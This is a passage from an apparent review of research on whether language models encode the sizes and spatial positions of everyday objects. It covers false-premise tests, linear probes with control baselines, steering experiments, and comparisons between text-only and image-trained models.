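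So a model that repeats a false statement may still know the correct answer. Without other instructions, it may reasonably assume that the user wants it to accept the statement. Shu and colleagues gave no instruction either way, and a person might also have answered from the printed sizes. Adding the line "The sizes below may be wrong" would have shown how much of the fall to 29% was due to this assumption.

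Writing out reasoning before answering doesn't prevent this. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models, including some that reason this way. In one control condition, they followed a contradicting document 95% to 99% of the time and never resisted it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, models most often adopted the false answer without mentioning any conflict. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the reply the user sees.

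Newer tests similar to CConS make the model reason from a false premise. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models on logic problems whose premises matched or contradicted the models' prior knowledge. Accuracy was 14% lower on average when the premises contradicted it. Prompting the models to reflect on the conflict first reduced the gap to 7%.

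Reasoning seems to help more here than with plain false statements. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, as when a general rule turns out to have an exception. Nearly all the models tended to keep their earlier conclusions, but the text-only Qwen3-32B did so less with reasoning switched on. Working out what a verb implies about two sizes is a similar, smaller problem, so a reasoning model would probably do much better on CConS than GPT-3 did, though this hasn't been tested.

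Larger models don't always use the context better. Shu and colleagues found that false size hints turned more right answers into wrong ones as models grew. *CUB* (2025) found that larger models generally made better use of passages from realistic sources, but worse use of short counterfactual sentences. The sums in the POSQA table are consistent with *CUB*, since GPT-3.5 Turbo kept more of its stored answers than the smaller Flan-T5 did. The two findings are compatible because a larger model starts with more right answers that a false hint can change, even if it also keeps more of its stored answers.

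### Plain size questions in 2025 and 2026

Most direct evidence on what newer models know about everyday sizes comes from studies with other aims. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) tested whether image-trained models use the picture when they estimate an object's size. They used a tape measure on about 99 different objects in 70 scenes, recording sizes from 0.8 to 245 centimetres, and wrote 331 questions such as "How tall is this microwave?"

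As a baseline, ChatGPT 5.5 answered the questions without the photographs and came within 10% of the measured size 36.9% of the time. One person who looked at the photographs came that close 39.3% of the time. The standard is strict, because microwaves and cups vary in size by more than 10% and ChatGPT could only guess the size of a typical one. Much rougher estimates would be enough to rank a microwave against a sofa.

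Meivar and colleagues call this a text-only baseline because the model got no image with the question, but its developer trained it on images as well as text. The result shows that a current model has stored good size estimates for household objects, but not that they came from text alone.

*AmaraSpatial-10K* (2026), which presents a collection of 3D models, reports a looser check. A language model estimated a range of plausible heights for each kind of object. For roughly 3,100 pieces of furniture and household goods, the ranges contained 91% of the heights measured from 3D models and 89% of those taken from manufacturers' specifications. How much knowledge this shows depends on how wide the ranges are, since a range from 10 centimetres to 3 metres would contain almost anything in a house.

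A third study, *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,400 written multiple-choice questions about what people perceive with their senses. Some concern relative size, but they are mostly about shapes and symbols, so the overall scores are little evidence of whether models know the sizes of things like sofas and mountains.

| Model | Trained only on text? | Test | Result |
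|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5, without the photograph | No | Size of an object, within 10% | 36.9% right |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Questions about perception (people: 86%) | 69.0% right |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Yes | The same | 62.3% right |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | One false sentence before a factual question | Followed it 98–99% of the time |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | The same | Followed it 94–100% of the time, depending on how well known the fact was |

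The best recent evidence on size in text-only models is still from Lehmann and colleagues, who asked about named buildings, mountains and rivers. Both of the older tests would be easy to repeat on Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can search. If the model ranks a cup as smaller than a sofa, a researcher could then check whether that comparison appears in the training data, and whether the model gives the same ranking when told that the sofa is in the cup.

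## Reading size and position from a model's activations

If a model answers that a cup is larger than a sofa, the cause may be the wording, the order of the two names or a general preference for the word "larger". A hidden-state probe avoids these problems because it estimates size from the model's activations instead of its answers. But researchers have to fit the probe to objects of known size, so some of the knowledge it seems to find in the model may come from the fitting.

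### From activations to a length

A probe for length takes four steps:

1. The researcher puts each object's name into the model, usually in a short sentence such as "The sofa is big", and records the activations at one point in the network. In BERT-base, this gives 768 numbers for each word.
2. The researcher looks up each object's length and takes the logarithm. Without it, an error of one metre would count the same for an ant as for a mountain.
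3. A program chooses weights that make the formula below come close to the true values for most of the objects.
4. The program applies the same weights to the remaining objects and measures the errors.

The formula is

predicted log length = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

where h₁ to h₇₆₈ are the activations for one object, and the weights w₁ to w₇₆₈ and the constant b are the same for every object. The language model itself doesn't change.

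The last step is essential because a program with 768 weights can fit the lengths of several hundred objects perfectly even if the activations are random numbers. Only its predictions for new objects can show whether the activations encode length.

### Predicting lengths from BERT

Zhang and colleagues built probes for length, mass and price, using the DoQ measurements from web pages. They gave the model the sentences "The X is big", "The X is heavy" and "The X is expensive". Other wordings, such as "The X is small", gave very similar results, so these probes were much less sensitive to wording than the fill-in-the-blank tests.

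Measurements of the same object vary, so the researchers divided each scale into 12 buckets, each covering about one order of magnitude. A classifier probe predicted how an object's measurements were spread across the buckets, and a regression probe predicted the logarithm of the median measurement. Either probe counted as correct if it picked the bucket with the most DoQ measurements for that object.

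The researchers compared activations from four sources. Word2vec is a program from 2013 that produces simple word vectors. ELMo is a text-only model slightly older than BERT. The other two were BERT-base and NumBERT, a version of BERT that they trained on text with all numbers in scientific notation, so that 314.1 became the digits 3141 and the exponent 2. They expected this notation to help the model link an object with an order of magnitude.

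| Activations from | Length, classifier | Length, regression | VerbPhysics, classifier | VerbPhysics, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% | 12% | 38% | 74% |
| ELMo | 43% | 23% | 47% | 72% |
| BERT | 42% | 24% | 49% | 71% |
| NumBERT | 40% | 22% | 54% | 76% |
| Baseline without activations | 24% | 24% | – | – |
| DoQ's own medians | – | – | – | 77% |

The baseline gives every object the average distribution of the training objects. BERT's classifier beats it by 18 percentage points on length, 18 on mass (33% versus 15%) and 9 on price (33% versus 24%).

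Zhang and colleagues compare BERT's 42% for length with a practical ceiling of 57%, the score of a program that picks a bucket at random in proportion to how many of the object's measurements fall in it. BERT gets a little over half of the way from the baseline to this ceiling. But a program that had all the measurements could score 100% by always picking the fullest bucket, and BERT gets only about a quarter of the way from the baseline to that score.

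NumBERT predicted the correct bucket slightly less often than BERT, but it scored better on a measure that penalises predictions more the further they are from the correct bucket. It also did best on VerbPhysics, so scientific notation probably helped a little.

For VerbPhysics, the researchers used the probes they had trained on DoQ to predict a value for each object in a pair, then compared the two predictions with the human label. The regression, which was no better than the baseline at picking buckets, did much better than the classifier here. It probably pulls its predictions towards the average, so a coin comes out too long and a ship too short, which puts both in the wrong bucket but keeps them in the right order. The classifier often puts two objects in the same bucket and so rates them equal. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the bucket scores that training on the median alone can't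 reliably extract size, but the VerbPhysics scores suggest that it extracts enough to rank objects.

### What it means that simple word vectors do as well

On the VerbPhysics comparisons, word2vec scored 74% and BERT 71%. The scores are close partly because the test leaves little room for a difference. DoQ's own medians score only 77%, and many of the pairs make no sense as comparisons. On the length buckets, where there is more room, BERT's classifier beat word2vec's by 12 points, so BERT's activations contain more information about length than word2vec's vectors.

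The word2vec score still limits what a successful probe can show. Word2vec gives a word the same numbers in every sentence and can't compare objects. If a linear formula can rank objects by size from those numbers, then text contains cues to size that a program can learn just by predicting neighbouring words. But word2vec need not represent size itself. Its numbers mostly reflect which words occur in similar contexts, so they separate vehicles from insects and furniture from cutlery. A probe trained on the lengths of some vehicles can then make a good guess about the length of another.

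The results on mass support this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested probes on animals alone, BERT's score rose from 33% to 41%. They take this as a sign that a narrower domain makes prediction easier, but the baseline doubled from 15% to 30%. Word2vec's lead over the baseline shrank from 11 points to 3, and BERT's from 18 to 11. So word2vec apparently contains much information about what kind of thing a word names but little about which animals are heavier than others. BERT contains more about the animals' relative weights. The smaller number of training objects may explain part of the drop in both leads.

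### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe that has seen many labelled examples may have learned the task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them.

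| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The neural network probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, since the same probe could learn almost any labels. Zhang and colleagues cite this result as a reason for using linear probes.

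*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure what Hewitt and Liang intended. Its new type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task with randomly assigned parts of speech. That score would make the probe very unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Control tasks are also less useful for size. They work for parts of speech because the same words appear in training and testing, so memorising pays off. A size probe faces new objects, and memorising a random length for "sofa" doesn't help with "piano". *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the idea to numerical targets by shuffling the true values among the items and calculating

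error reduction = 1 − (error with the true values ÷ error with shuffled values)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than one trained on shuffled values, and 1 means it makes no errors. For new objects, though, a probe trained on shuffled sizes can do little better than predict the average, so it serves as a baseline like the 24% of Zhang and colleagues.

A more demanding check is to probe the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people, and standard statistics found brain activity related to the people's emotions. In the paper, a probe could tell to some extent whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative from the activations of a BERT with random weights. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, which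 is enough for a probe to learn from. A probe for size might learn that names containing "truck" go with large objects. The paper recommends testing results against random networks, and reports that this removes some findings from probes and makes others much weaker.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found the same problem with prompts. They trained the prompt's numerical representation to retrieve facts from BERT, such as where a person was born, and got 48.6% right, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts. But the trained prompts also got some facts right with a randomly initialised BERT, which can't have stored any. The training examples contained regularities that helped with new items, such as that an organisation with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA.

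They then split the facts into easy ones, which simple models could predict from the training examples, and hard ones. On the hard facts, the trained prompts scored 33.0% and the handwritten ones 24.3%, so part of the improvement reflected what BERT had stored. Nobody seems to have done the same for a size probe by removing objects whose size a program can guess from the name.

### A floor from the text alone

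Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a general method for this. He first trains a simple program on the input text, without the language model, and calls its score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. A probe's result is then

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

He applied this to four published studies, including *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the coordinates of named places from Llama 2's activations. More flexible probes did hardly better, which suggests that the information is stored in a simple form.

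Garg's floor used only short letter sequences from the place names. It explained 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States, presumably because spelling reveals the language or region. The published probes explained 63% to 77% of the variation that the floor left unexplained, so Llama 2's activations contain more information about where places are than their names reveal. For places in New York City, the floor explained 33%, while the published probes explained 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Those probe scores could come entirely from borough names and street numbers.

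As a baseline for probes that read whether a statement is true, a program that saw only the letters and words scored near chance on most sets of statements. But it was right 97% to 99% of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe trained and tested on those statements can show almost nothing about the model.

### Size ratings in newer models

The 2020 results concern BERT and measurements from web text. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and people's ratings. It took 128 big and 128 small concrete words, such as "spaceship" and "dust", from the Glasgow Norms, in which people rated over 5,500 English words on size and other properties. It roughly matched the two sets for word length and frequency, so a probe could not rely much on those differences.

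For each model, they fitted a separate linear classifier to every attention head, one of the hundreds of small units that pass information between words. They trained the classifiers on 70% of the words and tested them on the rest. The table shows the text-only models. AUC is the share of pairs of one big and one small word in which the classifier scored the big word higher, so guessing gives 50% in both columns.

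| Text-only model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 68.1% | 82.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 62.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.9% | 84.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 75.8% |

The accuracy and AUC columns rank some models differently. Llama 3 has the highest AUC and the second-lowest accuracy. Yao and colleagues conclude from Mistral's accuracy that it has difficulty grasping size, but its AUC of 76% normally goes with an accuracy of nearly 70% if the cut-off between "big" and "small" is in the right place. Either the cut-offs were badly placed or the two columns summarise the attention heads differently, for example if one averages over all heads and the other gives the score of the best one. The AUC figures suggest that all seven models have some information about size.

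The test has only 77 words (30% of 256), so small differences between models are unreliable. The researchers compare the models with one another but not with simple word vectors, which might have scored as well. As with word2vec, a probe could do well by separating buildings and vehicles from small household things, without any finer information about size.

### Numbers that a model encodes but does not state

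A probe can also be right where the model's answers are wrong. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" All seven could compare two numbers in the same notation.

A linear probe recovered the size of each number from the activations with a typical error of 2.3%, but the typical error was about 19% on numbers in real scientific papers. Another linear probe, reading the activations at the end of the question, picked the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model. The models' answers in words were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, regardless of which was larger.

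The models probably do at least part of the comparison themselves, because the probe was accurate only on activations from later layers. If the probe could have worked out the answer from the digits, it should also have done well on the first layers, which are closest to the text.

But the probes had an advantage, because they had learned from many labelled comparisons while the models saw one solved example. Fine-tuning the models on the same kind of question raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, not far below the probes' 96%. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the models' lack of training on the task.

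The probes also generalized less well than the 2.3% error suggests. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variation among numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained only 34% of the variation among ordinary decimals. If the model had a single internal scale for magnitude, regardless of notation, both probes should have done much better.

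Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, found a similar gap for facts that models have to remember. They asked models for statistics about American counties, European regions and listed companies, and compared the answers with the estimates of a linear model fitted to the activations. For population, which many texts state, the written answers were at least as good. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, the linear model did substantially better. A few dozen labelled examples were usually enough to train it.

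Buckmann and colleagues tested the linear model on states missing from its training data, so that it could not do well just by learning that counties in one state resemble each other. Size probes could use the same precaution by training on animals and testing on furniture. Talmor and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned models on size comparisons, but the probes of Zhang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues did not.

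Text seldom states the sizes of cups and sofas, so they are probably more like the mortgage figures than like population. But a probe's accurate estimate doesn't prove that the model stored the figure. The model may represent only that a county is poor and rural, and the probe may have learned that such counties have more arrears. A probe could likewise work out a size from features such as "vehicle" and "carries passengers", even if the model never combines them.

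### Directions for above, below and behind

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* uses a probe to read positions from sentences that state them, such as "The cup is above the table". The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B, a text-only model, with 61 household objects and six spatial relations. The probe was 100% accurate in all three layers they examined.

This score has no headroom in Garg's sense, since a program that looks for the word "above" would also score 100%. A test of stored knowledge would have to use sentences that leave out the relation. Singh and colleagues' experiment on typical positions in rooms comes closest to this.

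The researchers were more interested in how the six relations are arranged in the activations. Each relation has a direction, the list of weights the probe uses to detect it. If the model had something like a map, "left" and "right" should point in opposite directions, and "above" plus "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the last layer they examined, "left" and "right" were within 15 degrees of opposite, but "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off, making them nearly unrelated. The sums of two directions missed their targets by about 67 degrees. After the researchers reduced the activations to the two or three dimensions in which the six relations differ most, "in front" and "behind" were within 6 degrees of opposite, and sums that didn't involve depth, such as "above" plus "right", were also about 6 degrees off. So the map-like arrangement exists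 in a small part of the activations.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model's activations may contain a size or a position that has no effect on its answers. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. In the spatial experiment they did this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model is running:

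new activations = old activations + α × direction

where α sets the strength of the push. They added the direction for one of the six relations just before the model wrote its answer, asked where the object was, and counted a success if the answer named that relation.

| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
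| Behind | 5 |

The researchers conclude from the overall success rate of 74.3% that the model uses this representation when it answers. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is several words long, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

In the successful cases, adding the "above" direction just before the answer may only have made the word "above" more likely, without changing anything like the position of the cup. A better test would ask a question that depends on the position but doesn't call for the word, such as whether the cup would fall if the table were taken away.

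In the study of numbers, the researchers tried another kind of intervention: during fine-tuning, they also rewarded the models for activations from which a probe could easily read the comparison. Six of the seven models then gave better answers than with ordinary fine-tuning, and average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%. This shows that better internal representations can lead to better answers. But the training changed the models, so it doesn't show that the original ones used the representations the probe had found, which the researchers list as a limitation.

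Interventions can mislead in two ways, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Large networks often have several routes to the same answer, so if a researcher removes the one the model normally uses, another may take over and leave the answer unchanged. Changing the activations can also open a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Nobody seems to have published an intervention on the sizes of everyday objects. A researcher could find the direction for length with a probe, add it to the activations for "cup", and ask the model whether the cup fits in a drawer. If the model then answered "no", and adding a random direction at the same strength had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the model uses the size that the probe reads.

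## Comparison with models trained on images

If text leaves out sizes and positions while pictures show them, a model that has also learned from pictures should do better than a text-only model on the same items. Liu and colleagues tested this and found that image-trained models scored much higher. But image-trained models usually differ from text-only ones in other ways. They have read millions of captions, they were trained on a different task, and researchers often need a different method to get their answers. Any of these differences could raise the score even if the pictures taught the model nothing about size.

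### A model that fills blanks and a model that draws

Liu and colleagues tested two models trained on images. One of them, VinVL, was trained on captioned pictures and on questions about pictures. Because VinVL can fill in blanks, they gave it the same sentences they gave BERT and RoBERTa, without pictures. In the sentence comparing a sofa with a mountain, it correctly gave "smaller" a higher probability (10.3%) than "larger" (6.7%).

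The other model generates pictures from text by combining VQGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a sentence. For each item, a program starts from random numbers and adjusts them over 600 steps to raise the picture's CLIP score for a prompt. To test size, the researchers used prompts such as "A sofa and a mountain" and compared the sizes of the two objects in the finished picture. To test position, they used prompts that described only the action, such as "A woman washes the car", and checked where the woman appeared.

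| | Size | Height | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two text-only models | 54.1% | 50.8% | 31.0% |
| VinVL | 61.8% | 64.5% | 56.1% |
| Picture generator, measured by a program | 54.8% | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| Picture generator, judged by people | 72.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

### Who supplies the answer when a person judges a picture

People recognised both objects in 86% of the size pictures, and the researchers scored the rest, which were too muddled to read, as random guesses. The generator was right on 76.5% of the readable pictures, so its overall score should be about 0.86 × 76.5 + 0.14 × 50 = 72.8%, which is close to the score in the table. Scoring unreadable pictures as guesses seems fair, because a text-only model also has to answer when it can only guess.

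The program's low scores come almost entirely from such guesses. Its object detector recognised both objects in only 15% of the size pictures, so the program guessed on the other 85% and scored 54.8% overall. When the detector recognised both objects, the program was right 81.6% of the time, but that covers only about 75 pictures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 90%.

The scores from human judges have a more serious problem, which is that people already know how big things are. If the generator draws a bird in front of a house and the bird takes up more of the picture, most people would still judge the house to be larger, and the generator would get credit for knowledge that came from the judge.

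The program is less open to this objection. It estimates how far each object is from the camera and multiplies the area of its rectangle by the square of that distance, since an object twice as far away fills a quarter of the area. Its best evidence comes from RelativeSize, the older dataset of obvious comparisons, where the detector recognised both objects in 40% of the pictures. On those items the program was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for VinVL and 47.5% for the better text-only model. The generated pictures seem to show relative sizes fairly well even when no human judges them. However, the software that estimates distance learned from real scenes and may rely on the usual sizes of objects.

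### The preference for "larger"

A picture contains no word for the generator to prefer, whereas VinVL and the text-only models have to choose between "larger" and "smaller".

To measure symmetry, Liu and colleagues generated a separate picture for each order of a pair, such as "a coin and a tyre" and "a tyre and a coin". The same object was larger in both pictures for 82.5% of the pairs. VinVL's answers for the two orders agreed for only 43.5%, not much more than RoBERTa-large's 37.5%.

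The formula for pairs answered correctly in both orders separates VinVL's preference from its knowledge:

| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Contradictory | Share of consistent pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 15% | 62.5% | 61% |
| VinVL | 34% | 10% | 56.5% | 77% |
| Picture generator, readable pictures | 68% | 15% | 17.5% | 82% |

When VinVL's two answers agreed, they were right almost as often as the picture generator's. This comparison favors VinVL somewhat, because a model with a strong preference is probably consistent mainly on easy pairs. Even so, much of the gap between the two image-trained models seems to come from VinVL's preference for "larger". Liu and colleagues suggest that VinVL learned this preference from captions. In COCO, one of its training sets, "sofa" occurs twice as often with words for large as with words for small.

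In the yes/no version of the items, the text-only and image-trained models had to give the same kind of answer. The text-only UnifiedQA answered the questions directly. The picture generator drew the scene in each question, and a version of VinVL trained to answer questions about pictures answered from the drawing. This method scored 52.4% against UnifiedQA's 51.3% on size, 59.4% against 58.4% on height, and 59.8% against 56.7% on position. Liu and colleagues write that their method outperforms UnifiedQA on all three, but with about 500 questions each, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Most of the picture generator's advantage disappeared when a model rather than a person interpreted its pictures.

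### Three models trained on the same captions

Li and colleagues tried to remove the difference in training text by training small versions of BERT, OPT and CLIP from scratch on the captions of YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures. All three had 63 million parameters, but only CLIP was also trained on the pictures.

| Trained on the same captions | Size | Height | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
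| BERT | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| OPT | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, with pictures | 62.6% | 54.0% | 67.5% |

The researchers scored CLIP differently from BERT and OPT, which weakens this as evidence that training on pictures helps. BERT answered yes/no questions, and OPT's answer was the sentence with the lower perplexity. CLIP can do neither, so the researchers used a method they had also tried on BERT-base. They counted an object as the smaller one if its summary was closer to that of "a photo of a small object". They could also use "large" instead of "small", and they reported whichever adjective worked best.

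With this method CLIP's answers can't be inconsistent or biased towards a word, because each object gets a single score and the scores put all 25 objects in one order. But the method also makes high accuracy by chance more likely. Every object appears in 20 pairs, so one misplaced object can make 20 answers wrong. If a model put the 25 objects in a random order, its accuracy would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with about 2 points for 500 independent guesses. The better of two unrelated random orders would average about 55%. CLIP's 62.6% is only about one and a half standard deviations above chance. Li and colleagues averaged over several wordings, which would reduce the effect of chance somewhat if the wordings gave different orders.

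When scored the same way as CLIP, the text-only BERT-base got about 66% on both size and height, while the original base version of CLIP got 61.4% on size and 62.3% on height. BERT-base did slightly better, but a gap this small could be due to chance.

Two improved image-trained models, DeCLIP and BLIP, scored 76.9% and 76.0% on size, both about three standard deviations above chance. On height they scored 68.1% and 69.8%. They very probably represent size, but they learned from different data than BERT did, so we can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the captions.

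### Captions without the pictures

VIPHY, by Singh and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that CapBERT, which they trained on captions alone, significantly outperforms image-trained models on both size and position.

VIPHY's size items come from photographs. A program multiplied the area of each object's outline by its estimated depth, sorted the objects in each photograph into five size clusters, and combined the results across photographs. This produced about 43,000 comparisons of 1,600 objects. As in its position test, VIPHY trained a linear classifier on each model's output, so CLIP's and BERT's answers were obtained in the same way.

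They also made two harder sets. In one, the paired objects are linked only through a third, such as A and C when one photograph shows A larger than B and another shows B larger than C. In the other, the objects have more specific names, such as "kitchen sink", but the added detail should hardly affect their size.

| Model | Learned from pictures? | Size | Pairs linked through a third object | More specific names |
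|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapBERT | No | 83.7% | 91.8% | 79.1% |
| FLAVA | Yes | 82.7% | 81.8% | 69.5% |
| ViLT | Yes | 78.5% | 86.2% | 57.3% |
| BERT-base | No | 78.4% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| VisualBERT | Yes | 77.0% | 77.7% | 64.0% |
| CLIP | Yes | 75.4% | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| DeBERTa-xxl | No | 74.7% | 69.8% | 66.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | No | 65.2% | 69.3% | 57.1% |
| UnifiedQA-large | No | 62.2% | 90.8% | 60.7% |

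On the main size test, CapBERT leads FLAVA by one point. With about 30,000 test items, that is more than sampling error, but retraining either classifier could change its score by as much. It is fair to say that CapBERT does "significantly" better than the other three image-trained models on this test, and better than all four on the two harder sets, where it leads by at least five points. It also leads all four on position.

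CapBERT had an advantage on the size test because it was trained on captions from Visual Genome, the photograph collection the test items come from. The classifier may also have learned some sizes from its roughly 8,600 training items, as it may have learned positions in the other test. Neither point explains why models trained on images did worse than one trained only on text, since the classifier's training items were the same for every model.

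CapBERT scored 84% and the caption-trained BERT in the experiment by Li and colleagues scored 50%, probably mainly because the researchers used different methods to get answers from the models. Ordinary BERT-base scored 49.9% with yes/no questions and 78.4% with VIPHY's trained classifier, although the items also differed. The captions differed too, since CapBERT's included descriptions by paid workers, who mention positions more often than people who post pictures on the web.

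Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues ran a similar control for colour. They trained CaptionBERT on the caption text that the image-trained model Oscar had learned from, and it matched human colour judgements better than BERT did but not as well as Oscar. So captions supplied part of Oscar's advantage and pictures the rest. For size, Oscar and BERT scored almost the same. A version of BERT trained to imitate Oscar did better than BERT with "larger" (84.6% against 80.0%) and worse with "smaller" (60.7% against 67.1%), which looks like a stronger preference for one word.

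### The same text, with and without the pictures

The cleanest and most recent matched comparison is *More Than Seeing*, in which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received the pictures that accompanied some of the text. The other received identical blank filler in place of every piece of each picture, so it is a text-only model that has read all the captions. The training data was 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of pictures with their accompanying text. The researchers trained a pair at each of six sizes, the largest using about 3 billion parameters for each token.

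They then gave both models 15 spatial tests written entirely in words, with five solved examples for each. At the largest size, the model trained with pictures averaged 44.3% and the one trained without them averaged 39.9%. Pictures helped at five of the six sizes, by 3.6 points at 128 million parameters but only about 1.2 points at 590 and 874 million. With one pair of models at each size, it is unclear whether gaps of about a point would reappear if the training were repeated. Size mattered far more, with the text-only models' average rising from 15.1% at the smallest size to 39.9% at the largest.

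The gains also depended on the task. Averaged over the training of the largest model, pictures added 5.2 points on planning tasks, 3.0 on navigation and 2.9 on locating objects. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given arrangement, the model trained with pictures finished at 27.6% and the one trained without them at 21.0%. For spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average gain was within 0.6 points of zero, although the model trained with pictures was slightly ahead on all three by the end of training.

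If pictures mainly helped by supplying facts that people don't write down, we would expect gains on physical common sense, the group of tasks closest to knowing how big things are. But the text-only model kept up there. The gains came on tasks that state the positions in the question and test whether the model can keep track of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the other tasks can be solved through language and rules. However, their physical questions cover much besides size, so a gain limited to size comparisons could have gone unnoticed.

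### Text-only models and their image-trained versions

Most recent image-trained models started as text-only models. A developer attaches a network that processes pictures to a finished text-only model and trains the combination further, usually on questions about pictures. Researchers can then give both versions the same written questions. Differences in their answers can't be attributed to the pictures alone, because the extra training also includes text.

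Yang and colleagues compared four such pairs on their test of 1,000 visual questions, only some of which concern size or position. One question is whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* compares pairs on scenes described in words and leaves out questions that need an object's absolute size.

| Text-only model | Image-trained version | Test | Text-only | Image-trained |
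|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | Visual questions | 32.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Visual questions | 31.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | Visual questions | 39.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | Visual questions | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Described scenes | 34.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Described scenes | 42.6% | 45.5% |

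The image-trained version is ahead in all six pairs, by between 0.7 and 4.5 points. People scored 85.2% on the visual questions and 74.4% on the described scenes, so the gains close very little of the gap to human performance. Yang and colleagues conclude that image-trained models have no clear advantage. Other changes to a model can also shift its score by as much. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, which is still text-only, scored 35.8%, about four points below the plain version. The image-trained model is 5.9 points ahead of the instruction-tuned version but only 1.9 ahead of the plain one.

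An average can also hide large gains and losses. On the described scenes, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 54% to 74% on spatial puzzles after image training, but fell from 34.4% to 24.8%, the level of random guessing, on judging compass directions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* also reports that image-trained models did better on its written puzzles about turning, and attributes this to visual training.

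Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, tested whether training on images changes how models handle text. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and shuffled the lines. They then showed models either the program or the drawing and asked how many of each shape the finished drawing would contain. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, the image-trained version of Mistral Nemo, did well with the drawing, but with the program they did no better than their text-only originals, whether or not they got examples and could reason first.

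Their hidden-state probes gave the same result as the models' answers. Classifiers predicted the number of shapes from the activations about equally well for the text-only and image-trained versions, and better for both than for a network with random weights. Image training had taught the models to answer questions about pictures without changing how they represented written descriptions of them.

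Singh, He and Linzen trained the image-trained model to produce, from the program alone, the activations it would have had if shown the drawing. Its answers to the written version improved substantially, although this training included no shape-counting questions. So the lack of transfer comes at least partly from how developers usually add pictures to a model.

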